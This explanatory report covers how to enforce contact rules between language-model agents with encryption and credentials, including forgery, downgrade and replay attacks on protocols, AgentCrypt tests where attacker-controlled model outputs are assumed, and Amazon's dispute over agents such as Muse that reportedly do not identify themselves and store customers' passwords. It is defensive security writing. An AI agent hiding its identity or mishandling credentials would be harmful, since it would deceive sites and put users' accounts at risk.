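Newer encryption schemes have had less scrutiny than TLS, and published security proofs can be wrong. LC-MUME, a version of matchmaking encryption for mobile devices, appeared in a leading security journal in 2023 with a proof that nobody could forge a sender's messages. In *Cryptanalysis of LC-MUME*, Sarkar (2025) showed how to forge such messages.

The scheme has no certificates that tie a sender's name to a public key. An attacker can therefore pick a private key, compute the matching public key, and substitute it for the real sender's. In the hospital example, A could write to L under H's name. L would look up what it believed was H's public key, and the message would decrypt correctly. On an ordinary laptop, the attack took 11 milliseconds for a message to 8 receivers and 1.2 seconds for one to 1,024.

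The attack requires the attacker to replace the public key that the receiver uses. A signed directory of keys would prevent this, but avoiding certificates was the point of the design. Sarkar instead suggests redesigning the scheme so that an attacker can't connect keys to real identities. The redesign would lose some of the simplicity that made the scheme attractive.

The break doesn't affect FEME, in which the authority issues the senders' keys, but it does mean an operator should be slow to rely on a new scheme for P_r. An agent could also sign its messages with a standard signature and its usual certificate. A forger would then have to break both the scheme and the signature, but the certificate would reveal who the sender was.

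### What exists for language-model agents

The attribute rules researchers have built for language-model agents run as ordinary software checks. Neither AgentGuard nor SEAgent uses encryption to enforce its policies. Luo and colleagues say that adding AgentGuard to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code. Ji and colleagues chose attributes for SEAgent because otherwise every new agent or tool might need new rules. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey defences for groups of language models in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, and also emphasise identification and context-aware access control.

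Nobody seems to have tried any of the encryption schemes between language-model agents. Öztürk and colleagues' title mentions multi-agent systems, but their agents are vehicles. PriSrv and PriSrv+ connect wireless devices, policy-compliant signatures are for payments, and Ateniese and colleagues applied matchmaking encryption to an anonymous bulletin board.

Speed is probably not the reason. A PriSrv+ handshake takes about 0.2 seconds of computing on a desktop, while the tasks in SAGA's tests took at least 28 seconds. Protected software like InterSAGE's kernel could hold the keys, so the language model wouldn't have to handle them.

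The harder problem is that an agent's attributes can change within minutes. If L gains a web browser, a gateway can refuse its next request, but L's key for "no internet access" works until it expires. Encryption is better suited to attributes that change slowly, such as the agent's owner or a yearly certification. It is most useful where no gateway can make the decision, such as when H leaves a record on somebody else's server, or when two strangers each want the other to reveal its attributes first.

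## How can one rule cover agents that use different encryption schemes?

Two agents can satisfy every condition of a contact rule and still be unable to read each other's messages, because their software encrypts differently. It is simpler for the hospital to decide once who may communicate and let the agents' software find a way to carry out the decision. If the hospital wrote a separate rule for each kind of encryption, somebody would have to keep the versions consistent.

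Encryption can differ in three respects:

| What differs | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | The hospital's agent H uses ML-KEM-768, a newer standard designed to resist quantum computers. The laboratory's agent L uses X25519, an older form of Diffie–Hellman. | L can't decrypt what H sends |
| Who holds the keys | H encrypts each network hop separately, while L expects only the two agents, or the members of a group, to hold keys | The agents disagree about who else can read a message |
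| Whether anyone can compute on encrypted data | A server adds up encrypted test results without decrypting them | With ordinary encryption, the server would have to see the results |

Differences in algorithm are the easiest to handle, since one program can support several algorithms. Who holds the keys matters more, because H may be willing to tell L something that it would not tell the company running the relay between them.

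### A decision that doesn't depend on the cipher

A contact rule takes the two agents' attributes and the context as inputs, so its answer doesn't have to depend on how the agents encrypt. The enforcement point can write the answer as a short signed statement, D, such as "H and L may communicate until 3 p.m., under version 12 of the rule". Any agent that can check the signature can use D with whatever encryption it has.

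On its own, D is easy to misuse, because another agent could copy it. The remedy is to tie D to one session. When two agents set up an encrypted session, they exchange random values and public keys in a handshake. Each agent can compute a hash, T, of the whole handshake, and two sessions practically never have the same T. The enforcement point signs both values together:

permission = Sign(D, T)

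H and L each compare the T in the permission with their own. If the advertising broker's agent, A, contacts L with a copy of the permission, the new handshake produces a different hash, so L refuses. The comparison also exposes an attacker between H and L that runs a separate session with each, because H and L then have different values of T.

The enforcement point should get the session hash T from both agents. If only H sent it, H could ask for permission to talk to L but send the hash of a session with A, and a relay that checks permissions might let the session with A through.

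The enforcement point has to wait for the handshake to sign T. If a permission instead names the two agents' public keys, as MAGIQ's does, the enforcement point can issue it in advance. But L would then have to remember which permissions it has already accepted, to prevent H from using one permission for several sessions.

The signature on the permission also uses an algorithm, so the decision isn't completely independent of cryptography. If some agents can't check newer signatures, the enforcement point can attach two, such as a 64-byte signature from the older Ed25519 and a 3,309-byte one from the post-quantum ML-DSA-65. An agent that can check the newer signature should require it. If it accepted either signature alone, an attacker who could forge the older kind could leave the newer one out.

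### Negotiating a cipher suite

If both agents are online, they can choose a cipher suite, which is a set of algorithms, at the start of the session. Usually one agent lists the suites it supports and the other picks the best one they have in common. The danger is a downgrade attack, in which someone interferes with the list. Suppose H and L both support ML-KEM-768 and X25519, and both have also kept an obsolete method for the sake of old equipment:

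1. H offers ML-KEM-768, X25519 and the obsolete method.
2. An attacker on the network deletes the first two from the list.
3. L sees only the obsolete method and picks it.
4. The attacker breaks the obsolete method and reads the session.

Neither agent has done anything wrong by its own lights, since each used the best method that the other seemed to support.

The defence is to sign the entire negotiation. L signs a single hash of all the messages it has sent and received, and H checks it against a hash of its own record. H's record contains an offer of three methods and L's contains an offer of one, so the hashes differ and H ends the session. The attacker would have to forge L's signature to hide the change.

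The signature should cover the whole negotiation. In 2015, researchers described Logjam, a downgrade attack on TLS 1.2 and earlier versions. In those versions, the server signed its key-exchange values but not the choice of suite. A final check covered the whole negotiation, but it used a key from the weakened exchange, so an attacker who broke that exchange quickly enough could forge the check too. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the whole handshake up to the signature.

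Signing doesn't help if the two agents share only an obsolete method, because the session is weak even though no one has tampered with the negotiation. The contact rule can address this by including the cipher suite in the context, c. For example, G could require a post-quantum suite for any session that involves patient records, and allow older suites for sessions about opening hours. The enforcement point can check this easily, because the suite appears in the handshake that T covers.

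### One message, several wrapped keys

Negotiation doesn't work if the recipients are offline, or if H wants to send one file to many agents with different software. H can instead encrypt the file once with a random 32-byte key, K, and then encrypt K separately for each recipient. Cryptographers call the second step wrapping the key.

Suppose the file is 1,000,000 bytes. H wraps K for L with X25519, for another hospital's agent with ML-KEM-768, and for any other suitable agent with attribute-based encryption, under the policy "health-certified AND (hospital OR laboratory)". Each wrapped copy of K is 48 bytes, including a 16-byte tag that reveals tampering. The recipient also needs some data to compute the key that unwraps it.

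| Wrapping method | Data for unwrapping | Wrapped copy of K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 bytes | 48 bytes | 80 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,088 bytes | 48 bytes | 1,136 bytes |
| Attribute-based encryption | 528 bytes | 48 bytes | 576 bytes |

The attribute-based figure is an estimate for a typical pairing-based scheme. It includes 96 bytes for the message as a whole and 144 bytes for each of the three attributes in the policy, but excludes the text of the policy.

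The three wrapped keys take up 1,792 bytes and encrypting the file adds 28, so the overhead is 1,820 bytes, or about 0.18%. Encrypting the file separately for each recipient would mean sending 3 MB. If H sent only 100 bytes this way, the overhead would be 18 times the size of the message. Wrapping the key with ML-KEM-768 for 1,000 agents would take 1.136 MB, more than the file itself, while a single attribute-based wrapping could serve all of them if they satisfied the policy.

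The drawback is that an attacker can read the file by breaking only its weakest wrapping. An attacker who can break X25519, for example, can recover K from L's copy without breaking ML-KEM-768. Adding one recipient with old software therefore weakens the protection for everyone. H should refuse to wrap K with any method too weak for the file, even if the contact rule allows the recipient.

This is easy to confuse with hybrid encryption, which also uses two methods but has the opposite effect. In a hybrid scheme, H and one recipient agree on a secret s₁ with X25519 and another secret s₂ with ML-KEM-768, and compute the wrapping key from both:

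wrapping key = F(s₁, s₂)

An attacker needs both secrets, so the wrapping stays secure as long as either method does. It is 1,168 bytes, only 32 more than with ML-KEM-768 alone. The extra bytes seem well worth adding for any recipient whose software supports both methods.

Wrapped keys also let a relay enforce G without decrypting the file. If the message lists A as a recipient, the relay can delete A's wrapped key, so A can't decrypt the file even if the file reaches it. This would stop H from sharing the file with A carelessly, but H could still deliberately send K to A some other way.

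### A gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts

When neither agent's software can be changed, a gateway can decrypt H's message, which uses ML-KEM-768, and encrypt it again for L with X25519. This works for almost any pair of schemes and lets the gateway check the message's content before passing it on.

The drawback is that the gateway can read everything. Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secured Communication and Limitations of Existing Protocols*, a draft posted with the IETF, points out that this is already normal for agents. Orchestrators and message brokers usually end the encrypted connections themselves, so they can inspect, change, withhold or replay messages. Agent2Agent doesn't require end-to-end encryption or signatures on the parts of a message.

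Signatures would solve some of this. If H signs the message before encrypting it, the gateway can still read it but can't alter it without L noticing. Serial numbers inside the signed text would let L detect repeated or missing messages.

A gateway also complicates the permission, because H and L no longer share a handshake. Each has a separate session with the gateway, with a different value of T, as if an attacker were sitting between them. The enforcement point therefore has to name the gateway and sign one permission for each side. H then knows that a third party can read the conversation, and H can decide whether to go ahead.

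How much secrecy the agents lose depends on who runs the gateway. A hospital that runs one for its own agents learns little that isn't already in its own records. An outside company that runs a gateway for a hundred hospitals can read all their messages, and so can anyone who breaks in. Running the gateway in an attested enclave would reduce this risk.

### Groups that admit members by credential

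Messaging Layer Security (MLS) is a 2023 internet standard for end-to-end encrypted groups. Members share a secret from which they derive their encryption keys. They replace the secret whenever someone joins or leaves, so new members can't compute earlier secrets and former members can't compute later ones. MLS arranges the keys in a tree, so a typical change in a group of 250 involves about eight levels of keys instead of 250 separate exchanges.

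This makes revocation much easier than with attribute-based encryption. If L loses its health-data certificate, the other members can remove it, and L can't read anything they send afterwards.

Chapman (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, an independent draft from July, describes how to use MLS with Agent2Agent. Each agent's identifier contains its Ed25519 public key. If H wanted to contact L, it would work like this:

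1. H downloads a key package from L, which contains a public key for setting up one session and L's credential.
2. H checks that the key in L's identifier is the same one that L uses to sign its MLS messages.
3. H creates a group, adds L and sends it a welcome message, from which L can compute the group's secret.
4. The agents exchange signed and encrypted messages inside ordinary Agent2Agent messages. Relays can see who is communicating, when, and how large the messages are, but not what they contain.

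Step 2 binds the identity to the session. Without it, A could publish a key package containing L's identifier and A's own key. The receiver must also check that the same agent signed and sent each message. Otherwise, a member of a larger group could resend another member's signed message as if that member had just sent it.

The credential in this design proves only that an agent controls a key, so the contact rule needs a separate credential to show that L can handle health data.

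The software also lacks parts of the draft. Chapman reports a working implementation on a small public network, but it doesn't yet perform the check in step 2, reject repeated messages or authenticate agents that submit messages. Chapman noticed these gaps only while writing the specification, so other agent software may well have similar gaps.

The draft also leaves some room for a downgrade attack. Agents may send signed messages without MLS, and the draft forbids this for personal data only "where an MLS session can be established". An attacker who blocked L's key package could make a session appear impossible. H should therefore send no patient records unless it can establish an MLS session.

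*Attribute-Based Authentication in Secure Group Messaging for Distributed Environments* (Soler, Dafonte and colleagues, 2024) adds the attributes that Chapman's credential lacks. A group publishes one or more sets of requirements, and an agent that satisfies any one set can join without an invitation. A laboratory network could accept either "health-certified, laboratory" or "health-certified, hospital". The agent shows only the required attributes and proves that an issuer signed them.

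Each newcomer creates a fresh signing key for the group and includes it in this proof. If A copied L's proof and attached its own key, the proof would be invalid. Soler and colleagues prove that outsiders can't join with forged attributes or change the group's requirements, assuming the underlying cryptography is secure.

They tested two kinds of credential. With the simpler kind, a key package took up 2,880 bytes, compared with 362 for a version that accepted any key. The simpler kind also lets different groups recognise the same member. The more private kind prevents this, but its key package took up 6,079 bytes, and adding a member took up to five times as long as in the version without credentials. Computing time still stayed below half a second in groups of 250. The download for a newcomer was a bigger drawback, reaching about 1 MB for a group of that size.

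Members can change the requirements later, but the new ones apply only to agents that want to join. If a group added "no internet access" after admitting A, the members would still have to remove A themselves. The system also lets every member propose changes, so a hospital would probably want to reserve that power for an administrator.

Each MLS group uses a single cipher suite that all its members must support, so MLS alone doesn't solve the problem of different algorithms. One agent with old software can keep the whole group from using a newer suite. The others can exclude that agent, or put it in a second group and connect the two through a gateway that belongs to both. *ABEAT* (2026) instead bases communication in changing groups on attribute-based encryption.

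### AgentCrypt's three levels

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, keep the policy separate from the encryption in a different way. They attach a policy to each piece of data, and ordinary software, which they call a wrapper, encrypts whatever leaves the agent according to that policy. The language model doesn't choose the keys. Their system, from the bank J.P. Morgan, has three levels:

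| Level | What the sending agent does | What the receiving agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends data unencrypted | Everything |
| 2 | Retrieves encrypted data and passes it on | Only data for which it has the right key |
| 3 | Computes on private data and sends the encrypted result | Only results for which it has the right key |

At Level 2, the system uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. In one example, an agent has to send Aron's salary to Aron's manager, Alice, but sends Aaron's by mistake. The wrapper has encrypted Aaron's salary for Aaron's manager, so Alice can't read the message. The agent fails at its task, but its mistake doesn't reveal Aaron's salary.

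At Level 3, the agent can read the data, and the danger is that a result may reveal its inputs. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She may read either answer, but which one she gets tells her something about Charlie. The wrapper prevents this by encrypting each result so that only people with access to all of its inputs can read it. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then:

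R(result) = R(input₁) ∩ R(input₂) ∩ … ∩ R(inputₙ)

Charlie's salary is one of the inputs, so Alice can't read the answer. This is another form of the label rule for language models, and it has the same drawback: each new input can shrink the audience but never enlarge it. Approved tools can make exceptions, for example by releasing an average to everyone in a department.

The encryption scheme is replaceable. Karthikeyan and colleagues use identity-based encryption but note that attribute-based encryption could take its place. For data that the agent must not see, they offer fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data and produce an encrypted result. Their online abstract still presents such computation as the main feature of Level 3, but in the current paper it is optional.

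Homomorphic encryption is slow, which is a good reason to leave it optional. On a server with four virtual processors, sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds. An alternative homomorphic scheme was roughly ten times slower at sorting 64 numbers. Homomorphic encryption can convert a result from the database's key to a particular user's key without decrypting it. This helps when agents have different keys, but not when they use different algorithms.

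The paper reports that agents completed the task correctly in 84% of 914 scenarios and kept private data private in all of them. But the total appears to count one set of 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type of mistake, and agents avoided each type at least 94% of the time. In the other 338 scenarios, which the paper classes as attacks, agents were correct about 63% of the time, judging by the paper's figures. When data had to travel four hops from agent to agent, it reached the right recipient in only 48% of cases.

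The wrapper encrypts the output whatever the agent does, so the perfect privacy score is not very surprising. The security proof is better evidence than the tests because it holds even if an attacker controls every output of the language model. The proof assumes that nothing leaves the agent except through the wrapper.

The proof also assumes that the policies are correct. When the researchers removed the policies from some data, the system refused all 120 requests for that data. But if somebody labels a diagnosis as public, the wrapper will treat it as public. AgentCrypt also can't control what authorised recipients do with data after decrypting it.

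### What an enforcement point can see

How much an enforcement point can check depends on how the agents encrypt. The table assumes that nobody has broken the encryption.

| Arrangement | Content | Attributes | Addresses, sizes and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get a permission, then connect directly | No | Only those they showed to get the permission | No |
| Agents negotiate end-to-end encryption through a relay | No | Only those they showed to get the permission | Yes |
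| Wrapped keys, sent through a relay | No | Those named in any readable policy | Yes |
| Gateway that re-encrypts | Yes | Any that the agents present | Yes |
| MLS through a relay | No | Those in the credentials, if membership changes are readable | Yes |
| AgentCrypt's wrapper | Yes, except for homomorphically encrypted data | The data's policy and the recipient's permissions | Yes |

After two agents connect directly, the enforcement point cannot monitor any of their communication. The permission's expiry time can still limit the session, but only if the agents respect it.

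*Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging* (2024) explains that some MLS messages can be public, meaning that the sender signs them but doesn't encrypt them. If a group announces its new members this way, the relay can read a newcomer's credential, apply the contact rule and refuse to deliver the announcement if the newcomer doesn't satisfy it. The relay would then enforce the rule on membership without being able to read the conversation. If the group encrypts its announcements too, the relay can only guess its members from the addresses on the messages.

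### Inspection and secrecy

End-to-end encryption is compatible with a contact rule, which needs only attributes and context, but it conflicts with controls that depend on a message's content. A relay can't search an encrypted message for a patient's name or filter out a malicious instruction. An organisation that wants both secrecy and inspection has to choose where the messages can be read.

A gateway is convenient because one program can inspect everything, but it also collects everything in one place, the hospital gives up end-to-end secrecy, and the inspection may miss some obvious violations. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested a compliance agent that decrypted data, checked the request and encrypted the data again. It did well at blocking requests for another named person's records, but it let through requests to identify the person with the highest or lowest score, although its instructions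 described these as privacy violations.

Inspecting messages at the two ends usually seems better. The hospital's software can check H's message before encrypting it, and the laboratory's software can check it again after decrypting it and before L reads it. No relay has access to the unencrypted text, and each organisation inspects only data it is entitled to see. However, the hospital has to trust the laboratory's filter, which someone at the laboratory could switch off. Hardware attestation could show that the filter is running.

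Homomorphic encryption would in principle let a relay inspect encrypted messages, but if sorting 50 numbers that way takes two and a half minutes, running a language model over every message is far too slow.

The receiver's software can also check conditions the sender attached. Chapman's messages carry a signed purpose and expiry time, and the receiver's software must reject purposes it has not approved. A dishonest receiver can ignore both conditions, as it could any declared purpose.

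Even a gateway that reads every message could miss information hidden in innocent-looking text, which weakens the case for giving up secrecy. It would still catch careless leaks, which are probably much more common, but filters at the two ends can catch those too.

Encryption leaves some information exposed whichever way the hospital decides. MLS doesn't hide the addresses, sizes or times of messages. If H contacts a cancer laboratory straight after a patient's appointment, anyone watching the network can guess why. The agents could send messages of a fixed size at fixed times, but this would waste capacity and delay urgent results.

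### When an algorithm has to go

On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026) urged operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency told them to list the public-key algorithms they use, switch to TLS 1.3 and deal with equipment that they can't update. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030.

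In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

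Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a blunter warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. If he is right, it could affect much of the technology for contact rules. X25519, Ed25519 and the one cipher suite that Chapman's draft requires all use elliptic curves, as do the pairings behind PriSrv+ and AgentCrypt's identity-based encryption. The government's post-quantum standards offer replacements for ordinary key exchange and signatures, but not for attribute-based or identity-based encryption.

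There are doubts about the replacements too. According to Otto, Anthropic published separate results that week which weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The results don't lead to a practical attack, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any systems in use. The sensible response is to move to the new standards now, preferably in hybrid form, while making the next replacement easier.

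A contact rule is easier to maintain if it refers to a list of approved cipher suites rather than to particular algorithms. The operator can then remove an algorithm from the list without rewriting the rule. Each permission and credential should include the name of the algorithm used to sign it, and receivers should check that name against the list, since an attacker could write anything in that field.

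Every receiver should support a new algorithm before any sender depends on it. Chapman describes the same constraint for versions of Agent2Agent, where a receiver can support the old and new versions at once, but a sender that has switched can't reach a receiver that hasn't. Receivers can refuse the old algorithm without cutting anyone off only after the senders have switched. Until receivers refuse it, a downgrade attack remains possible. Signing the negotiation won't stop the attack if the old signature algorithm is the one that has failed, because the attacker can forge the signature.

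Encryption and signatures also have different deadlines. An attacker can record H's messages today and decrypt them years later, and Tsai quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Let x be the number of years a record must stay secret, y the number of years until H switches to stronger encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. H has a problem if:

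x + y > z

If patient records must stay secret for 20 years and the switch takes one year, the old encryption has to remain unbroken for 21 years. Replacing it soon protects only the records that H has not yet sent.

Signatures become unsafe once someone can forge them. Long-lived credentials are at greater risk than short-lived permissions, because a forger can't use a permission that has already expired. Suppose an issuer signed L's health-data certificate with Ed25519, and the certificate is valid until 2029. If Ed25519 fails in 2027, A could forge the same kind of certificate for itself and date it 2026, and the signature wouldn't reveal the forgery. The issuer should re-sign its certificates with a new algorithm before the old one fails. If it doesn't, a public log that recorded L's certificate before the failure could still show which one is real, provided that the log's own security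 doesn't depend on the broken algorithm.

Chapman's draft makes this kind of replacement especially difficult. An agent's identifier is its Ed25519 public key in another form, so anyone can check a signature without looking anything up. But if L changes its key, its identifier changes too, so every issuer has to reissue L's credentials and every partner with L on a list has to update the entry. The draft allows other cipher suites, but agents that use a different signature algorithm need an additional proof linking the new key to the old identifier, and the draft leaves the format of that proof to a later version. Until then, agents that want the identity check have to stay with the X25519 and Ed25519 suite.

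## Who issues the credentials, and who gets shut out?

When the laboratory's agent L shows its health-data certificate, the hospital relies on whoever signed it. A careless issuer may certify agents that don't qualify, which makes the contact rule unsafe. An issuer may also refuse agents that do qualify, whose owners then lose access to every network that requires the certificate. Cryptography can't prevent either problem, because a signature is valid whether or not the decision behind it was fair.

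### Six possible issuers

| Issuer | What it knows best | What it could gain by refusing | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | The agent's tools, permissions and task | Very little | Any receiver that doesn't believe it |
| The model's developer | The model version and its test results | Customers for its own agents | A court or competition authority |
| A platform, such as an online store | How the agent has behaved on that platform | Protection from rival agents | A court or competition authority |
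| An industry registry | Who the owner is and which rules it has accepted | Protection for existing members | An appeals panel, if it has one, or a competition authority |
| An independent tester | How the agent did in the tester's own tests | A reputation for strictness | Another tester, or whoever accredits testers |
| A government | Legal identities and licences | Political control, or an advantage for domestic companies | A court, if it is independent |

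Owners want their agents admitted, so they are more likely to certify too much than too little. Testers have a weaker incentive to do the same if the owner pays for the test and can switch to another tester after a failure.

Platforms probably have the strongest motive to refuse credentials, since many sell agents of their own. Governments can confirm identities better than anyone else, and China's Ministry of Public Security does this in the scheme described earlier. But an owner who falls out with the government could lose a credential for reasons unrelated to safety.

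None of the six knows enough to vouch for a whole agent. The developer knows which model L runs on but not which tools the laboratory has added. A tester may know how well L reads laboratory codes but not who can change its settings. A contact rule should therefore specify which issuers it accepts for each attribute.

It can also accept several issuers for the same attribute. Suppose three issuers each certify 5% of unsuitable agents and refuse 5% of suitable ones, and their mistakes are independent.

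| The rule requires a certificate from | Unsuitable agents admitted | Suitable agents refused |
|---|---|---|
| One particular issuer | 5% | 5% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Admitting agents with credentials from any two of the three issuers reduces both wrongful admissions and wrongful refusals by a factor of about seven. The reduction is smaller if the issuers share a motive. For example, three registries run by established laboratories might all refuse the same newcomer.

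### Adopted standards and drafts

Choosing an issuer is easiest inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, so it can issue all the credentials itself. In the second, several organisations follow agreed rules and could share a registry. The third covers open environments, which have no central authority, and their report lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure. The report maps who could act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations.

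Some of the groundwork is finished. OAuth is an adopted internet standard, and the World Wide Web Consortium has standards for verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers. The Agent2Agent protocol has reached version 1.0. Google created it and handed it to the Linux Foundation in 2025, so a single company no longer controls the specification.

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds that developers have largely settled on Agent2Agent for communication between agents and the Model Context Protocol for access to tools. Many approaches to identity and delegation are still competing, with no clear winner. Edwards compared downloads and other public data from 19 November 2026 and found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most used. He runs two companies in the field, so he has a stake in which approach wins.

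Agent Name Service, still a draft, is also a Linux Foundation project. Its technical steering committee sets the project's direction and resolves disputes over project decisions, which is different from hearing owners' complaints about refused registrations.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is developing a specification called KYA-OS (for "Know Your Agent"). Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, donated it in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of compliance. Level 1 works with existing logins, Level 2 adds credentials for delegation and a way to revoke them, and Level 3 adds permanent audit records. A contact rule that relied on KYA-OS would have to specify the level, since an agent at Level 1 may have no credential that anyone can revoke.

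Several groups discussed identity and delegation at IETF 127, the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. One was AUDIT, an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. Flanagan, who took part, points out that people want to identify agents for different reasons, such as settling liability, blocking attacks or protecting a business model, and that each reason requires different information. Sometimes the service doesn't need to identify the agent.

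The US government's work is at a similar stage. In February, NIST was still asking, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which information is essential to an agent's identity and whether that information should be fixed or depend on the task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

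NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff blog post from August 2026, draws on those comments. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it, and recommends building on standards such as OAuth. These recommendations are not binding. NIST considers consumer agents a harder case, because a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell them from humans. Official guidance described by Enterprise Security Tech similarly recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

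The best-known disclosure laws protect people, so they don't fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. California forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Neither rule would make A identify itself to L. For now, that duty is more likely to come from a contract, such as a network's membership agreement or a website's terms of use.

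### How a website checks an automated visitor

Websites have decided which programs to admit for decades, mostly on weak evidence. A program traditionally identifies itself by putting its name in a text field, and any other program can use the same name. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should avoid, but a program can ignore it.

Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare developed, replaces the copied name with a signature. It builds on an adopted internet standard for signing web requests and works like this:

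1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent's software signs each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting, the time and an expiry time.
3. The site, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site looks up the operator in its own policy and allows, limits or blocks the request.

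A request signed for one store is useless at another, because the signature covers the store's name. Someone who copies the request could still send it to the same store until it expires, unless the store also checks for repeats.

Edwards finds that Web Bot Auth is the most downloaded of the identity efforts, but it shows only which agent is making a request, not whom the agent acts for or what that person authorised. In the general formula, verification gives the site reliable evidence for one attribute in P_r, its demands on the sender, but doesn't give the agent a right to enter.

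### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant broke its terms and did not identify itself as an agent. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant, on the grounds that it needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the customer's.

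The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the main federal law against computer intrusion forbids unauthorised "access", and that the court decided it was the user who accessed Amazon's site, using Perplexity's assistant as a tool. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

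The decision covered a temporary ban under federal and California computer-access laws, and the lawsuit continues. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case leaves open whether a site's terms can keep out an agent that a customer has chosen.

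The ruling also didn't require Amazon to let any agent in. The evening before it filed the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

### Security or exclusion?

Amazon has a reasonable security argument. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. But even if the storage is safe, when an agent logs in as the customer, the retailer can't tell which of them placed an order. For this reason, NIST warns against sharing credentials.

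Critics object that Amazon also profits from keeping these agents out. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools. Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's remark that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, considers the ruling legally and technically right. The appeals court thought a ban would reduce consumer choice.

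Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, which signed requests would solve. It also objects to Muse's use of customers' passwords. Delegation tokens would make the passwords unnecessary, but only if Amazon agreed to accept the tokens. If a store offers agents no safe way to log in, customers who want to use an agent will probably give it their password.

Amazon also complains that Muse bypasses its personalised shopping pages. No credential could resolve that complaint, because it concerns how Amazon sells. Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that outside shopping services should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, which would let Amazon refuse Muse even if Muse met every security condition.

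Better identification makes agents easier to exclude. A site can't reliably block an agent that resembles a human visitor, but it can block every request signed with Meta's key by changing one line of its policy. An agent's maker therefore has little reason to sign requests unless sites give honest agents something in return, such as a promise to admit any agent that meets published conditions. A platform that says it restricts agents for security would also be much more convincing if it applied the same conditions to its own agents.

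Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents and how payments will work. Payment could settle some of these disputes, since a store might accept a fee to replace lost advertising revenue. Fees would also favour companies that can afford them.

### When "health-certified" means two things

Even honest issuers may define the same attribute differently. Suppose the hospital's scheme calls an agent health-certified if it encrypts patient data and deletes it within 30 days, while the laboratory's scheme requires encryption, deletion within 90 days and a yearly audit. Neither certificate meets the other scheme's definition, because the laboratory's allows agents to keep data for longer than 30 days and the hospital's doesn't require an audit. A program that compares only the words "health-certified" would accept both.

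The safest solution is to break the attribute into its conditions. L could keep its certificate and add a credential for deletion within 30 days, and neither scheme would have to change. Each credential should also name the definition and version it uses, since a scheme may change its requirements later.

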